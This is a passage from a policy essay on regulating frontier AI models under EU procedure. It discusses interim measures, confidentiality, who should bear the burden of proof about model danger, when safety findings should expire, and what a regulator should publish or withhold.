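To impose interim measures, the Commission needs both urgency and a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. A 57% chance that a model is dangerous doesn't meet the second requirement by itself. Officials would have to connect it with a breach, for example by showing that the developer knew about the failed test and did nothing. Article 5 sets no maximum duration for interim measures, so the Commission should include an end date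 or a review date.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. Three weeks is enough to point out a wrong model version or a missing transcript, but probably not to repeat a large evaluation. A developer that wants to repeat one can ask for an extension, and the Commission will consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

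The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the complete, unredacted file, but they can't pass on what they read. An outside expert could therefore check whether the questions in a confidential test were fair without giving the developer a chance to train its model on them. The developer has no right to see internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel, so it may never learn how much the panel's members disagreed.

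The Commission can require a company that claims confidentiality to justify the claim for each document, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. To disclose something against the company's wishes, the Commission must give the company a week's notice. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week.

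### Who should bear the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose nobody knows whether the test in the example detects 60% or 90% of dangerous models. If the developer has to show that its model is safe, the regulator should assume 60% and delay the release. If the regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, it should assume 90% and allow the release.

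The strongest reason to place the burden on developers is that they hold the evidence and can usually produce more of it at the lowest cost. In the example, the developer could settle the argument by showing that the test catches at least 83% of models with the capability. If the regulator has the burden, a developer can benefit from not running that check. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed approval process would require companies to demonstrate safety before they could sell a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators might eventually approve some training runs in advance, but only if assured that the risks are low.

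The main objection is that nobody can prove a new product safe. *The Precautionary Principle* (Hathcock, 2000) called such proof an impossible demand for new foods. Hathcock worked for an association of supplement makers, which had an interest in the answer, but the point applies to AI too. Kaur calculates that for any rate of harmful answers below about one in 70,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean results can't halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than half of it. A rule that required proof from such tests would in effect ban the model.

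The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that expensive approvals could favour large companies, and that regulators might come to depend on the industry's expertise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the view that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than license models, because licensing would limit developers' freedom to experiment. In a LessWrong discussion of *Reframing the burden of proof*, one reader worried that strict rules would hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one release first. Another preferred the term "burden of evidence".

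Developers of the most capable models should have to produce enough evidence for an informed decision, including evidence of how well their tests detect the danger, and should bear the consequences if they don't. The regulator should have to give reasons for any restriction and show that a milder one wouldn't be enough. It should also need stronger evidence to withdraw a model that people already depend on than to delay a release, because a mistaken withdrawal does more harm than a mistaken delay.

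Under EU policy, those who allege a danger must usually demonstrate it, except with products such as medicines and pesticides, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. Authorities can shift the burden of proof to a producer in particular cases, but the European Commission wrote in 2000 that this "cannot be made a general rule". Reversing the burden is also politically difficult in the United States, where the strictest state AI bills have failed and more modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

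### When a finding should expire

A finding applies to a model with the tools and safeguards it had when it was tested. Suppose the model in the example passed the better test, which left a 1.2% chance that it was dangerous, and the developer then connects it to software for designing proteins. If there is even a 1% chance that the new tool gives a safe model the dangerous capability, the total chance of danger rises to about 2.1%. That is above the cut-off, so the decision to release may no longer hold, even though the tool probably makes no difference.

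The same model can also require different findings depending on where it is used. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses Google's safety argument for using a model internally. The argument relied on Google's own monitoring and controls, which customers don't get when they buy access to the model.

Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically, which requires officials to list the changes that would make them lapse. Besides further training and new tools, these could include weaker filters, a larger computing budget for each task, release to a new group of users, and events outside the developer's control, such as a new jailbreak or an incident with a similar model. The EU Code's safety margin is supposed to cover some later improvement, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave such margins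 out of their own frameworks. A fixed end date, perhaps after six months, would cover changes that nobody thought to list.

Developers change their products too often to repeat every test each time. They could rerun a short set of tests after a listed change, and the full evaluation only if the results differ. The finding should also state what happens in the meantime, for example that a new tool stays off until the short tests are complete. Otherwise a finding could expire with no effect on the product.

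EU law has a weaker version of this. Under Article 6 of Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the systemic risks change significantly, the developer breaks its commitments, or the decision relied on incomplete or misleading information. But this is only a power to reopen a case, so someone has to notice the change and decide to act.

Restrictions also need conditions for ending them. Under the European Commission's (2000) guidelines, authorities should review precautionary measures as new data arrive and keep them only while the evidence is incomplete and the risk is too high. If a regulator keeps a model off the market because of a weak test, it should state which result would change its decision.

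### What to publish and what to withhold

The regulator should publish its decision, the model version and safeguards the decision covers, how many times worse it considers a wrongful release than a delay, the range of starting probabilities it used, and the conditions under which the finding expires. It should do this for approvals as well as restrictions, because people can't judge its standards if they see only the models it stopped. Publishing a judgment that a wrongful release is 50 times as bad as a delay will start arguments, but the public has a right to have them.

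For each test, Kaur wants developers to report the threat it represents, the number of independent trials, the number of harmful results, and how often the same procedure flags models known to be dangerous and models known to be acceptable. Developers could report all of this without showing an attacker how to do anything. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one measure for which a developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

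Some material should stay confidential:

- **Dangerous instructions.** A report can say that a model gave a working method for growing a virus without printing the method.
- **Test questions.** Developers could train their models on them.
- **Security weaknesses.** The regulator can withhold details of a gap in a company's monitoring until the company has closed it, and then publish them.
- **Trade secrets and the names of confidential sources.** A secret about how a company trains its models can stay out of a public report even if officials relied on it.

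The regulator should describe each omission in general terms and say whether its decision depended on the omitted material. The descriptions that companies must supply when they redact documents for the Commission would be a good starting point. A company that wants to withhold an embarrassing result should have to explain what harm publication would do beyond damaging its reputation, because embarrassment alone does not make a result a trade secret.
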